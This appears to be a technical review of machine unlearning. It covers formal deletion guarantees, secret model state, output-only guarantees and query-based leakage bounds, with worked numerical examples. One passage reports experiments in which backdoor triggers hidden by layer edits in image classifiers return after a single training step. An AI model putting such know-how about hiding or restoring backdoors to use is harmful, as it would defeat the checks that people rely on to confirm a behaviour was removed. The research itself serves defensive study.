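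Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that deleting a record from a vector database leaves a trace. These databases commonly link each embedding to its neighbours in a graph to speed up searching, and deleting a record doesn't restore the links that would have existed without it. As evidence, they compared the top five results for a query before and after deleting the first-ranked record. The average embedding of the five moved by a median of 0.1522, compared with 0.0412 when they deleted a similar record from outside the top five.

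The drift in this comparison probably reflects the deleted record's absence, and doesn't show that any of its influence remains. If a record is among the top five, deleting it correctly brings in a replacement, which moves the average. The stronger evidence is that rebuilding the whole index from the surviving records gave the same drift of 0.1522. A rebuilt index is what the operator would have had if the record had never been there, apart from random choices and the order of insertion. Anyone who can compare the results before and after may notice the record's absence even if the deletion is perfect. Finding leftover links would require comparing the index after deletion with several indexes built without the record.

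There is much better evidence that deleted data survive where queries cannot reach them. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. The interface returned nothing for the deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still on disk because the database had only marked them as deleted. A model that converts embeddings back into text recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the locations from 98 deleted biographical records. In a stricter test, Chakraborttii and colleagues chose 50 deleted records that mentioned people or places found nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered such details from nine of them.

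A black-box adversary would not see these embeddings, so the outputs may show no trace of the deleted data even though the full-state guarantee fails. The embeddings still matter if somebody steals a backup or a later version of the software starts reading them.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, which reduced recovery to 0% in their tests. Their cipher XORs the data with a pseudorandom stream, so it is a practical version of the Alice's bit example. The encrypted record reveals nothing by itself, but anyone who also has the key can recover the original. They warn that the protection disappears if the key stays on disk, and that an ordinary delete command in SQLite can leave it there.

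Keeping facts in a store can also make forgetting easier. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a language model that learns to look facts up in an external memory, so that an operator can delete a fact by removing its entry. On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, deleting entries kept the model useful and passed the usual statistical test of forgetting, which means only that the test found no significant difference from retraining (p > 0.05). The model's factual precision fell substantially when the researchers switched retrieval off, which suggests that much of its factual knowledge was in the memory. Particular facts could still remain in the parameters, so an operator would have to check both the memory and the parameters.

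### Deletion-as-compliance

The full-state guarantee covers what the operator holds after a deletion, but not what other people saw before it. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) covers both. It compares a real world, in which Alice sends data to a collector and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, in which she never contacts the collector. Everyone else, called the environment, may interact with the collector in any way.

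The collector is deletion-compliant if no test T can distinguish the two worlds from the collector's final memory and the environment's view taken together:

|Pr[T(memory, view) = 1 in the real world] − Pr[T(memory, view) = 1 in the ideal world]| ≤ a negligible amount.

As usual in cryptography, "negligible" means shrinking faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. Later papers call this definition of deletion deletion-as-compliance or deletion-as-confidentiality.

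The condition on memory also applies to metadata. If a server stores files side by side and erases one, the gap may reveal the file's size or even its owner. A history-independent data structure prevents this because its layout in memory reveals only its present contents, not past insertions or deletions.

The condition on the view is more demanding, because it applies even if Alice never regrets sharing her data. The collector may not sell her data, show it to other users, or give anyone a prediction that noticeably depends on it. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues point out in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that this rules out exact sums and public bulletin boards, since other people inevitably see the effect of Alice's contribution. Private file storage can satisfy the definition, and so can a model trained with differential privacy, which the collector doesn't need to update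 unless too many people ask for deletion.

Garg and colleagues also propose a weaker version for collectors that share data with others who promise to delete it on request. Both versions are meant for honest collectors, because no definition can stop a dishonest one from making a secret copy.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, try to separate deletion from secrecy. Their definition lets other people know about Alice's data, but anything left in the collector's memory after deletion must be reproducible from what those people have seen. A bulletin board can meet this definition. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that the definition permits too much, because a board that records who has read each post could keep Alice's post forever once somebody had read it.

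### Deletion-as-control

Cohen, Smith and colleagues instead ask whether the operator could explain its present state without Alice. Let R be the random numbers that the operator's system used, and let q be the messages that everyone except Alice sent to it. A simulator chooses alternative random numbers R′, and the system runs again from the start with R′ and only the messages q. The system satisfies (ε, δ)-deletion-as-control if some simulator always achieves two things:

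- R′ and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.
- With probability at least 1 − δ, the second run ends in exactly the same internal state as the first.

The second run repeats other people's messages unchanged, even if Alice influenced them. If Bob copied Alice's post onto a bulletin board, the board may keep his copy but must delete hers. The operator may use or publish her data freely before the deletion, but afterwards it may keep only what it could have obtained from other people.

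Cohen, Smith and colleagues give their own XOR example, which satisfies the definition perfectly. A system starts with a random string R as its state, XORs every message into it, and ignores requests for deletion. If Alice's messages XOR to a string a, the system could have reached the same state without her by starting from R′ = R ⊕ a, which is just as random as R. This works because the system does not keep R. In their model, a system can read each random number only once, so to use R later it must copy R into its state, where the definition applies. A system that stores both R and the XOR of R with the messages fails the definition.

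Garg and colleagues' model let systems reread their random numbers without counting them as memory. A collector could therefore encrypt all its data with a key made from those numbers and never delete any of it. Cohen, Smith and colleagues noticed this loophole and closed it.

Deletion-as-control also permits an operator to train a model with differential privacy, discard the data, and then do nothing when people ask for deletion. This is reasonable for one person, who had almost no influence on the model, but the guarantee for a group weakens in proportion to the group's size. If every contributor withdrew, the operator could keep an accurate model, although retraining would leave a model trained on no data. Cohen, Smith and colleagues accept this weakening as unavoidable for statistics that an operator publishes once and never revises.

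### System-aware unlearning

Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, change the reference point. They think it unrealistic to protect against an attacker who knows the whole retain set, because a system cannot leak records that it never used or stored. Let I(D, D_f) be everything in the system after it trains on D and deletes D_f. Their definition requires that for every D there is a subset D′ ⊆ D such that, for every D_f,

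I(D, D_f) and I(D′ \ D_f, ∅) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

Setting D′ = D gives the full-state guarantee, while choosing a smaller D′ makes deletion less work. Suppose a system trains on a random sample of 100 records and discards the rest. If one of the 100 people asks for deletion, the operator may retrain on the remaining 99, and if anyone else asks, the operator doesn't have to do anything. The usual definition does not allow retraining on the 99, because retraining on the retain set would draw a new sample of 100.

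When the operator of a support vector machine deletes a support vector, retraining on the whole retain set may turn another record into a support vector and move the decision boundary far. Under system-aware unlearning, the operator can instead retrain on only the remaining support vectors.

System-aware unlearning can save a lot of memory. Lu and colleagues cite a proof that exact unlearning of linear classifiers, in the usual sense, requires storing the entire dataset. Their own algorithm, which is exact in the system-aware sense, learns from a record only if few similar ones came before it, and stores only the records it learns from. For T records with d features each, it stores on the order of d · T^κ · log T records, where the operator sets κ between 0 and 1.

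The definition forbids keeping the deleted record and rejects the example of Alice's masked bit, but it still allows information to leak through the choice of which retained records are in D′. Lu and colleagues state a theorem that the surviving part of D′ reveals no more about the deleted data than the whole retain set does. The proof treats that choice as if it carried no information, but the deleted records may have determined it.

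Suppose a system receives records from Alice, Bob and Carol, and Alice's record contains a secret bit. If the system has all three records, it keeps Alice's and Bob's when her bit is 0, and Alice's and Carol's when her bit is 1. If it has fewer than three, it keeps them all. On request, it erases Alice's record. This satisfies system-aware unlearning with ε = δ = 0 if D′ is the pair of records the system kept before the deletion. But anyone who knows the rule and that Bob and Carol both took part can infer Alice's bit from whose record remains. If the system is a nearest-neighbour classifier and Bob and Carol have different labels, a single query reveals the bit.

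This system fails the full-state guarantee, deletion-as-compliance and deletion-as-control, because retraining on the retain set would keep both Bob's record and Carol's. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues may leak in a milder way. It can skip a record because it used a similar one, and it does not go back for the skipped record after deleting the one it used. They reply that an attacker could not know the skipped record existed, which is plausible for private data but much less so if the training set is public or the attacker contributed the record.

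## What is lost if only the predictions have to match retraining?

An operator who cannot meet the full-state guarantee, or does not want to spend the resources it requires, can promise only the output guarantee. A parameter guarantee implies the output guarantee if the system answers from its parameters alone. The output guarantee does not imply a parameter guarantee, because many parameter vectors can give the same predictions, and which of them the system holds can depend on the deleted data.

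### Two weights with the same product

Suppose that training the earlier model f(x) = a·b·x with Alice's record always ends at the weights (a, b) = (2, 0.5), and training it without her record always ends at (1, 1). Both products are 1, so both models answer every query x with x. If Alice asks for deletion and the operator changes nothing, the output guarantee holds with ε = δ = 0, even against an adversary who submits every possible query. But anyone who reads the weights can tell that the model was trained on her record.

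The weights could hold much more than this one fact. Any pair (t, 1/t) gives the same predictions, so the digits of t could encode Alice's whole record.

Now the operator continues training on a new example with x = 1 and target 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. Both models predict 1, so both have an error of −1. A gradient step changes a by −0.1 × error × b and b by −0.1 × error × a.

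| Weights before | Weights after | Prediction at x = 1 before | Prediction at x = 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1 | 1.21 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2.05, 0.7) | 1 | 1.435 |

An adversary can now tell the two models apart with a single query, because the size of the change depends on a² + b², which is 2 for one model and 4.25 for the other. No query to the earlier release could reveal this value. The guarantee for that release was true, but it did not cover what the operator later computed from the weights.

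Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, prove a general version for networks whose last layer combines a list of features φ(x) linearly. Let K(x, x′) be the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), and suppose an unlearned and a retrained network agree on all the inputs being compared. If both then take one gradient step on the example x′, changing only the last layer, their predictions on x differ by

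η · ‖g‖ · |K_r(x, x′) − K_u(x, x′)|,

where η is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction, and K_r and K_u belong to the retrained and unlearned networks. In the two-weight model, a·x is the feature and b is the last layer. Updating only b gives predictions of 1.1 and 1.4, and the formula gives the same gap, 0.1 × 1 × |1 − 4| = 0.3.

### The publishing function and the secret state

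Neel and colleagues' definition of unlearning distinguishes between what an operator keeps and what outsiders see. The operator receives a sequence of requests u₁, u₂, …, each to add or delete one record, and Dᵢ is the dataset after request i. The unlearning algorithm R takes the previous dataset, the new request and a starting model θᵢ, and returns a secret model θ̂ᵢ. A publishing function f_publish then turns the secret model into the public one, θ̃ᵢ = f_publish(θ̂ᵢ).

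R is an (ε, δ)-unlearning algorithm for A if, for every initial dataset, every sequence of requests and every i,

f_publish(R(Dᵢ₋₁, uᵢ, θᵢ)) and f_publish(A(Dᵢ)) are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable,

where each update starts from the last secret model, θᵢ = θ̂ᵢ₋₁. The secret models are a secret state: the operator uses them for later updates but does not hold them to the guarantee. If the condition holds when each update starts from the last published model instead, θᵢ = θ̃ᵢ₋₁, Neel and colleagues call the algorithm "perfect". The operator can then throw away each secret model after publishing. Only the published model and the current dataset remain, so this amounts to a full-state guarantee for each release.

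The publishing function is an output function that returns a complete set of parameters, so outsiders can read the published weights as well as query the model.

The Descent-to-Delete algorithm trains a model by gradient descent. For each request, it takes a few more gradient steps on the updated data, starting from the previous model. Before publishing a model, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. The retrained reference model gets noise from the same distribution.

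The method works best when the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least some m > 0 everywhere. Suppose the curvature is also at most M and the slope at most L. Each gradient step then multiplies the distance to the bottom of the bowl by at most γ = (M − m)/(M + m). Changing one of n records moves the bottom by at most 2L/(mn), or 4L/(mn) if the dataset may shrink to half its original size. After I steps per request, the secret model is always within

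(4L/(mn)) · γ^I / (1 − γ^I)

of the bottom, however many requests have come before. The noise only has to hide a gap of about that size.

With L = m = 1, M = 3, n = 1,000 and I = 5, each step at least halves the distance to the bottom. The secret model stays within 0.00013 of the bottom, and noise with σ = 0.0013 is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

Suppose the model estimates the mean of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with half the squared difference as its loss. Alice's number is 0.9 and the other 999 average 0.5, so training returns 0.5004. After she asks for deletion, the correct answer is 0.5. Unlearning halves the error five times, which brings the secret estimate to 0.5000125. Someone who sees the secret estimate and knows the procedure and the remaining numbers can recover Alice's 0.9 by multiplying the remaining error by 32 and by 1,000 to get 0.4, then adding 0.5. The published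 estimate has noise about a hundred times larger than this error, so someone who sees only that estimate has an advantage of only about 0.004 in telling unlearning from retraining.

### What the operator gains by keeping a secret

Neel and colleagues compare the two kinds of unlearning. In their results below, d is the number of parameters and "error" is the amount by which the published model's training loss exceeds the minimum. The formulas leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

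| Loss | Model kept for the next update | Error | Steps for request i | Steps to retrain to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Secret | d·e^(−I)/(ε²n²) | I | I + log(εn/√d) |
| Strongly convex | Published | d·e^(−I)/(ε²n²) | I·log i, with I at least log(d/ε) | I + log(εn/√d) |
| Convex | Secret | (√d/(εnI))^(2/5) | I | (εnI/√d)^(2/5) |
| Convex | Secret | (√d/(εn√I))^(1/2) | I·i² | (εn√I/√d)^(1/2) |

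For strongly convex losses, secrecy helps little. Starting from the noisy published model takes some extra steps to undo the noise, but the error is the same. In the full theorem, the extra steps grow only with log log i, which is slower than in the table.

A loss that is convex but not strongly convex has no separate local minima, but it may be almost flat near its minimum. Neel and colleagues found no useful perfect algorithm for such losses and left the problem open. Their secret-state algorithm adds a small penalty, (m/2)‖θ‖², which makes the loss strongly convex. The penalty must be small to avoid distorting the answer, so γ is close to 1 and each step makes little progress. That is enough for an operator who starts from a secret model near the minimum. An operator who starts from the published model must first remove the last release's noise, which takes on the order of 1/m steps. By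 the formulas, this is about as slow as retraining. With a million records, 100 parameters, ε = 1 and I = 10, the third row of the table gives 10 steps per request, compared with about 250 for retraining.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares Newton's method with and without secret state. For strongly convex models with about as many parameters as records, one Newton step per deletion suffices with secret state, and two suffice without it. If the guarantee must cover the whole sequence of releases together, two steps suffice with secret state and three without it. These results assume Gaussian input data and deletion requests that do not depend on earlier releases.

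Their simulations show why the extra step is needed. In logistic regression with 1,200 records and 300 parameters, the published model at the start of the 300th deletion was on average about 3,350 times the permitted distance from the retrained solution. One Newton step reduced this to 139 times, and the full update reduced it to 0.03 times, before fresh noise was added.

Deep networks have nonconvex losses. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) proves (ε, δ) guarantees for a version of Descent-to-Delete that covers such losses, but concludes that Rewind-to-Delete suits them better. Rewind-to-Delete returns to an earlier training checkpoint and continues from there on the retain set. If the operator keeps that checkpoint for future deletions, it is also secret state, because the deleted data helped to produce it.

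### Weak unlearning by filtering the scores

Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2022), in *Machine unlearning*, drop the demand on the parameters altogether. Their "weak unlearning" requires that a classifier's output scores have the same distribution as a retrained classifier's. (Neel and colleagues use "weak" for something unrelated, an algorithm whose cost per request grows polynomially with the number of requests, as in the last row of the table.)

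The definition draws an input at random and compares only the scores, without recording which input produced them. A cat-and-dog classifier that swapped its answers could therefore pass if the two classes were equally common and their scores symmetrical. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by comparing the predictions at each input separately, but this does not protect against an adversary who combines answers. Suppose a retrained model answers two yes-or-no queries with independent coin flips, while the unlearned model uses one flip for both. Each answer alone has the same distribution under both models, but an adversary who sees two different answers knows that the model was retrained. The output guarantee therefore has to cover the full record of queries and answers.

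Baumhauer and colleagues want to delete an entire class, such as one person's photographs from a face recogniser. Their classifiers compute features f(x) and multiply them by a matrix W to get one score per class. The method, linear filtration, works as follows:

1. For each class, average the score vectors that the model gives to examples of that class, and make these averages the columns of a matrix A.
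2. Build a matrix B of the averages the new model should have. For the remaining classes, these are the old averages without the deleted class's entry. For the deleted class, the operator chooses a vector z.
3. Compute F = B·A⁻¹, which maps the old averages to the new ones, replace W with F·W, and delete W.

Suppose the classes are airplane, ship and dog, and pictures of airplanes get average scores of (8, 2, −4). Removing the airplane score leaves (2, −4), which has a mean of −1. If the ship and dog scores average 3 on pictures of ships and dogs, an adversary can tell from the lower scores on airplanes that the model once had an airplane class. The preferred version, "normalisation", adds 4 to both remaining scores to raise their mean to 3, which gives z = (6, 0).

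To test filtration, Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 networks on all of CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-10 without the airplanes, then applied filtration to the networks trained on all the data. They then trained attack models to tell from one score vector which group a network belonged to.

| Dataset | Attack advantage after cutting out the class | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.09–0.15 |
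| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.59–0.64 | 0.33–0.44 |
| AT&T Faces | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.46 |

The ranges cover three attack algorithms, and all the figures are for inputs from the deleted classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 69.2%. The filtered scores still did not match those of retrained networks. On a separate measure of the difference between score distributions, normalisation reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 from 0.115 to 0.038, but two batches of retrained networks differed by only 0.015.

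The improvement also depends on the adversary seeing raw scores. Normalisation changes every entry of z by the same constant and, because F is linear, shifts all the remaining scores for any given input by an equal amount. Such a shift doesn't affect the output of softmax, the usual function for turning scores into probabilities. An adversary who sees only probabilities or labels therefore gets the same answers as if the operator had just cut out the class. This explains why normalisation changed none of the predicted labels in the tests.

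Filtration leaves the features f(x) unchanged, so the layers before the last one keep whatever they learned about airplanes. Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledge a more extreme case, in which a dishonest operator trains a new model without the deleted data, answers every query from it, and keeps the old model too. This fully satisfies weak unlearning, so they say the definition applies only to operators acting in good faith.

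Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) show in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that the old knowledge can even be stored in the same network. They take any acceptable model and add all the original model's features to a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero, so the outputs do not change for any input.

### What the operator then has to protect

If only the outputs have to match retraining, the guarantee holds only while nobody can see more than the outputs. It does not cover a thief who copies the weights, an employee who can open them, or a buyer who acquires the company. The operator also has to recheck the guarantee before publishing the weights or changing the interface to return scores instead of labels.

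Fine-tuning access is easier to overlook. Some services let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples without showing them its weights. These customers can take the gradient step that separated (1, 1) from (2, 0.5).

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests this directly on small language models by training "students" to reproduce the outputs of an "oracle" that had never learned the unwanted skill. Students that started from a model with the skill relearned it quickly during fine-tuning, while those that started from random weights relearned it more slowly. Both kinds had the same target outputs, so the difference points to something left in the starting weights.

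Bhattacharjee and colleagues reversed unlearning faster in image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model give the attacker's chosen label. Using a tenth of the poisoned training images, they edited either the last layer or a middle one, whichever did better on validation data. This cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8% for three kinds of trigger. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the rate back to between 76% and 100%, while a clean model stayed at 1–2%. Reversing an edit to a middle layer took five steps. The experiment is evidence that editing one layer can hide a behaviour without removing it. It is not evidence that an output guarantee held and then failed, because the edited models did not match retraining even before the extra training. Retraining without the known tenth left the backdoor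 working.

Hidden differences can also affect ordinary uses of a model. Dolgova and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove 20% of an image classifier's training data, froze the resulting features, and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy, while the unlearned ones ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. Accuracy was generally lower in networks missing more of the retrained network's features.

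All these tests should compare the unlearned model with a retrained model given the same access. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can substantially recover a forgotten class even from the hidden features of a network never trained on it, because features learned from other classes carry over. An operator therefore needs to remove only what fine-tuning brings back more easily in the unlearned model than in a retrained one.

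Neel and colleagues accept that keeping a secret state requires "additional trust in the security of the training system" but call this "orthogonal to privacy". They point out that differential privacy also usually protects only published results. Protecting the internal state as well is a stronger property called pan-privacy. They also note that perfect unlearning does not guarantee privacy, since an attacker who compares models from before and after a deletion may still identify the deleted record. Their published models satisfy differential privacy, which limits that attack even though the operator keeps a secret state.

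This is a good answer for an algorithm like theirs, where fresh noise protects each release. It is much weaker for linear filtration or the two-weight model, which add no noise before the hidden information can reach a later release. It also assumes that the person asking for deletion trusts the operator. Alice may want the company itself to erase her data, and Garg and colleagues' definition of deletion-compliance covers the company's memory. She would have to trust the company for as long as it keeps updating the model, because in the worst case a hidden state can leak a deleted record completely over a series of releases.

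## How much can an outsider learn from a limited number of queries?

An output guarantee covers every query an adversary could send, but an outsider may send only a few dozen or a few thousand before running out of money or being cut off by the operator. An operator whose model only roughly matches a retrained one needs to know how much those queries reveal. Bounds on the information per query go back to *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020).

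### From the forget set to the answers

Golatkar and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, I(A; B), which is the average amount by which seeing B reduces uncertainty about A. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits, so learning the result of a fair coin flip provides ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information.

They treat the forget set as a random draw that the attacker does not know, and assume that the attacker knows the retain set. Training produces weights w, and a "scrubbing" procedure S, their name for an unlearning algorithm, turns these into S(w). The attacker submits n inputs, **x** = (x₁, …, xₙ), and receives the network's scores or probabilities, f_S(w)(**x**). If y is whatever the attacker wants to know about the forget set, such as whether it contains Alice's photograph, the whole process is the chain

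y ↔ D_f → w → S(w) → f_S(w)(**x**).

The answers depend on the forget set only through S(w), and y is a fact about the forget set, so

I(y; f_S(w)(**x**)) ≤ I(D_f; f_S(w)(**x**)) ≤ I(D_f; S(w)).

The first quantity measures what the attacker learns about y. The second limits what any black-box attacker can learn from these queries, and the last limits what a white-box attacker can learn from the weights. This is the same post-processing argument, with leakage measured in nats instead of ε and δ.

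Mutual information is an average over possible forget sets, so it can be low even when the answers fully reveal one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely forget sets, and the answers are the same for all but one. The mutual information is only 0.008 nats, yet anyone who sees that set's answers knows which data the operator deleted. An (ε, δ)-guarantee does not allow this, because it has to hold for every forget set.

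### The two formulas

Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so Golatkar and colleagues use an upper bound that is easier to calculate, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model. KL(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, and it is zero only if P and Q are equal. Any reference that does not depend on the forget set gives a valid bound, though a poor choice makes the bound looser. The natural choice is a model trained on the retain set alone.

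They then assume that scrubbing moves the weights to h(w) and adds Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, while the reference adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ₀ to the retrained weights. Their Proposition 1 gives a bound for each kind of attacker:

White-box: I(D_f; S(w)) ≤ E[Δwᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δw + d(Σ, Σ₀)]

Black-box: I(D_f; f_S(w)(**x**)) ≤ E[Δfᵀ (Σ′ₓ)⁻¹ Δf + d(Σₓ, Σ′ₓ)]

The symbols have these meanings:

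- E is the average over forget sets and random seeds, with both models in each comparison trained from the same seed.
- Δw = h(w_D) − w_Dr is the gap between the scrubbed and retrained weights before either receives noise, where w_D comes from training on all the data and w_Dr from training on the retain set.
- Δf is the corresponding gap between the two models' outputs on the queries.
- Σₓ = JΣJᵀ and Σ′ₓ = J′Σ₀J′ᵀ describe the noise once it reaches the outputs. Each row of J is the gradient of one output with respect to the weights of the scrubbed model, and J′ is the same for the retrained model.
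- d(A, B) = tr(AB⁻¹) − ln|AB⁻¹| − k, for k × k matrices, is a penalty for a mismatch between the two kinds of noise. It is zero if A = B.

In both formulas the first term is a squared gap divided by the variance of the noise that hides it.

The paper's main text has a plus sign before the logarithm in d, which can make the penalty negative, but the proof in its appendix has the correct minus sign. The formulas also omit the factor of ½ in the KL divergence between two Gaussians, so the limits they give are valid but twice as large as necessary. More seriously, the black-box formula treats the outputs as a linear function of the weights over the range of the noise. This is an approximation for a real network, so an attacker might learn more than the formula's limit.

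### Why many equivalent weights help

Different weights can give the same outputs, as (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) did in the model f(x) = a·b·x. In large networks, the weights can move in many directions with almost no effect on the outputs. Golatkar and colleagues call these directions the null space. If Δw lies in the null space, the white-box bound may be huge while Δf is close to zero.

The number of queries matters because an answer consisting of one number depends on the weights only along the direction of its gradient. Suppose each of a network's million weights is 0.01 away from its retrained value, and both models have independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 on every weight. Each weight adds (0.01/0.1)² = 0.01 nats to the white-box bound, for a total of 10,000. If a query's gradient is unrelated to Δw, the vector of weight differences, the black-box bound is about 0.01 nats for one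 query and about 1 for a hundred such queries. The bound for one query reaches 10,000 only if the gradient points exactly along Δw.

### A worked example

A model with two weights shows how much the black-box bound depends on the choice of query. Suppose both procedures add independent noise with standard deviation 1 to each weight, and let Δw = (0, 3), so only the second weight still differs from its retrained value. The white-box bound is 3² = 9. If the output is linear in the weights, the black-box bound for one query is as follows.

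| Gradient of the query | Gap in output, Δf | Variance of the noise in the output | Black-box bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 9 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.3 | 100.01 | 0.0009 |

A query with gradient (1, 0) reveals nothing because its output doesn't depend on the second weight. A query with gradient (0, 0.1) reveals as much as white-box access would, although the output gap is only 0.3. The query in the last row has the same output gap, but the noise from the first weight is much larger than the gap.

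Golatkar and colleagues warn that similar outputs do not guarantee that little information leaks, and that an attacker could look for queries with a small gradient. In this example only the gradient's direction matters, not its size, since (0, 10) also gives 9. Size can matter in a real network, where the scrubbed and retrained models have different gradients. If a query's gradient nearly vanishes in the retrained model but not in the scrubbed one, the reference output has almost no noise to hide a gap.

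Restoring the missing factor of ½ turns the bound of 9 into a KL divergence of 4.5. At that divergence, an observer who sees the answer to the best query can tell the scrubbed model from the retrained one 93% of the time. This works only if the interface reports the output precisely, since rounding to whole numbers could hide a gap of 0.3.

### The experiment

Golatkar and colleagues tested their scrubbing method on two image collections, one from CIFAR-10 and one of faces. Each had 500 training images, 100 from each of five classes, and they removed 25 images from one class. They pretrained two networks, All-CNN and ResNet-18, on a larger set of classes, then fine-tuned them on the 500 images.

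The method approximates the network as linear in its weights, so it can calculate where training would have ended without the forget set and move the weights there in a single step. It then adds noise, with more in directions that matter less for predictions on the retain set. An earlier method by the same group mainly added noise, and it needed so much that it lowered accuracy on the retained images.

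Their membership attack uses the entropy of the output probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. They trained an attack classifier to separate retained images from test images by entropy, then counted how many of the 25 forgotten images it classified as training data. The count should match that for a retrained network. Their method produced counts within the range for retrained networks, but fine-tuning on the retain set did not, and the older method could overshoot.

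At the same test accuracy, the black-box bound for one query was far below the white-box bound. Adding noise lowered both bounds but raised test error. Queries with images from the forget set leaked much more than queries with retained or test images. This makes membership inference a greater concern, because that attacker already has the record in question and can submit it as a query.

The evidence comes from very small datasets and a simple attack. The calculation stores a matrix with (c·|D_r|)² entries, where c is the number of classes. The matrix has about 5.6 million entries for 475 retained images and five classes, but 250 billion, or a terabyte at four bytes each, for the full CIFAR-10 training set. The bounds also compare the scrubbed model with a retrained one, so evaluating them exactly requires the retrained model that unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. The bounds are more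 useful for comparing methods in research than for certifying a particular deletion.

### How many queries it takes to tell two models apart

In Golatkar and colleagues' setting, the operator draws the noise once and answers every query from the same noisy weights, so repeating a question reveals nothing new. Other systems sample a new answer each time, as a language model does when it samples words. Repeating a question then helps the attacker, and the KL divergence between the two models' answers determines how much.

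Suppose an attacker knows that a system contains either a certain retrained model or a certain unlearned model, and considers the two equally likely. If it contains the retrained model, each answer raises the log odds in that model's favour by, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions. An error rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is about 4.6, so at 0.01 nats per answer the attacker needs roughly 460 queries. A divergence of 0.01 nats is modest, as when one model answers "cat" 50% of the time and the other 57%.

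Dine and Furon (2026), in *Exact Unlearning from Proxies Induces Closeness Guarantees on Approximate Unlearning*, give a more careful version in an appendix. Their attacker sees only labels, sampled independently, and wants the same error rate α whichever model is inside. The attacker's verdict is post-processing of the answers, so it cannot have a larger KL divergence than all the answers together. The number of queries N must therefore satisfy

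N ≥ (1 − 2α) · ln((1 − α)/α) / KL,

where KL is the average divergence per query. For an error rate of one in a thousand, they calculate 138 queries at 0.05 nats and 69 at 0.1 nats. At 0.01 nats and a 1% error rate, the formula gives 450.

This is a minimum. An attacker who can stop as soon as the odds are good enough needs about 450 queries on average, but one who must set the number in advance needs about 1,080 if the two models are similar on every query. Attackers who see probabilities instead of sampled labels may need far fewer, since they can tell 0.50 from 0.57 with a single query. Dine and Furon therefore describe sampled labels as the hardest case for the attacker.

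For a language model, each sampled token (a word or word fragment) counts as an answer. If two models differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a single response of several hundred words may be enough to tell them apart.

### What the query counts leave out

Dine and Furon measured these divergences for a classifier that separates vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, after removing all the airplanes from its training data. They allowed each unlearning method at most a tenth of the time that retraining takes. Their own method, LDA-2C, fits simple statistical models to the retained and forgotten data and uses them to correct the classifier's scores. The query counts below come from their formula with a 1% error rate.

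| Model compared with a retrained one | KL on forgotten airplanes (nats) | Minimum queries | KL on test images (nats) | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.010 | 450 | 0.0011 | 4,100 |
| LDA-2C | 0.48 | 10 | 0.062 | 73 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 2.7 | 2 | 0.27 | 17 |
| Original model | 5.0 | 1 | 0.49 | 10 |

LDA-2C had the lowest divergence on the airplanes of any method compared. It labelled 61.9% of them as vehicles, close to the retrained model's 59.1%, but an adversary might still be able to distinguish the two models with ten well-chosen queries. As in the earlier experiment, the forgotten images are the most revealing queries.

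The top row shows that a query count does not measure forgetting. Two retrained networks differ because of their seeds, so an attacker with exact copies of both could eventually tell which one produced the predictions without learning anything about the airplanes. A real attacker is unlikely to have such copies and has to consider all the models that retraining might have produced. A parameter guarantee limits what that attacker can learn from any number of queries.

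A small average difference can also include a few records that are easy to identify. Suppose an unlearned model matches the retrained one on 24 forgotten images and differs by 0.25 nats on the 25th. The average is 0.01, which suggests an attacker needs 450 queries, but one who queries only the 25th image may need as few as 18. Dine and Furon acknowledge that a handful of forgotten examples may remain perfectly identifiable, and say that their analysis implies no (ε, δ)-guarantee. Their procedure is also mostly deterministic, so someone who knew it, the full dataset and the original model could in principle try every possible forget set until one reproduced the unlearned model.

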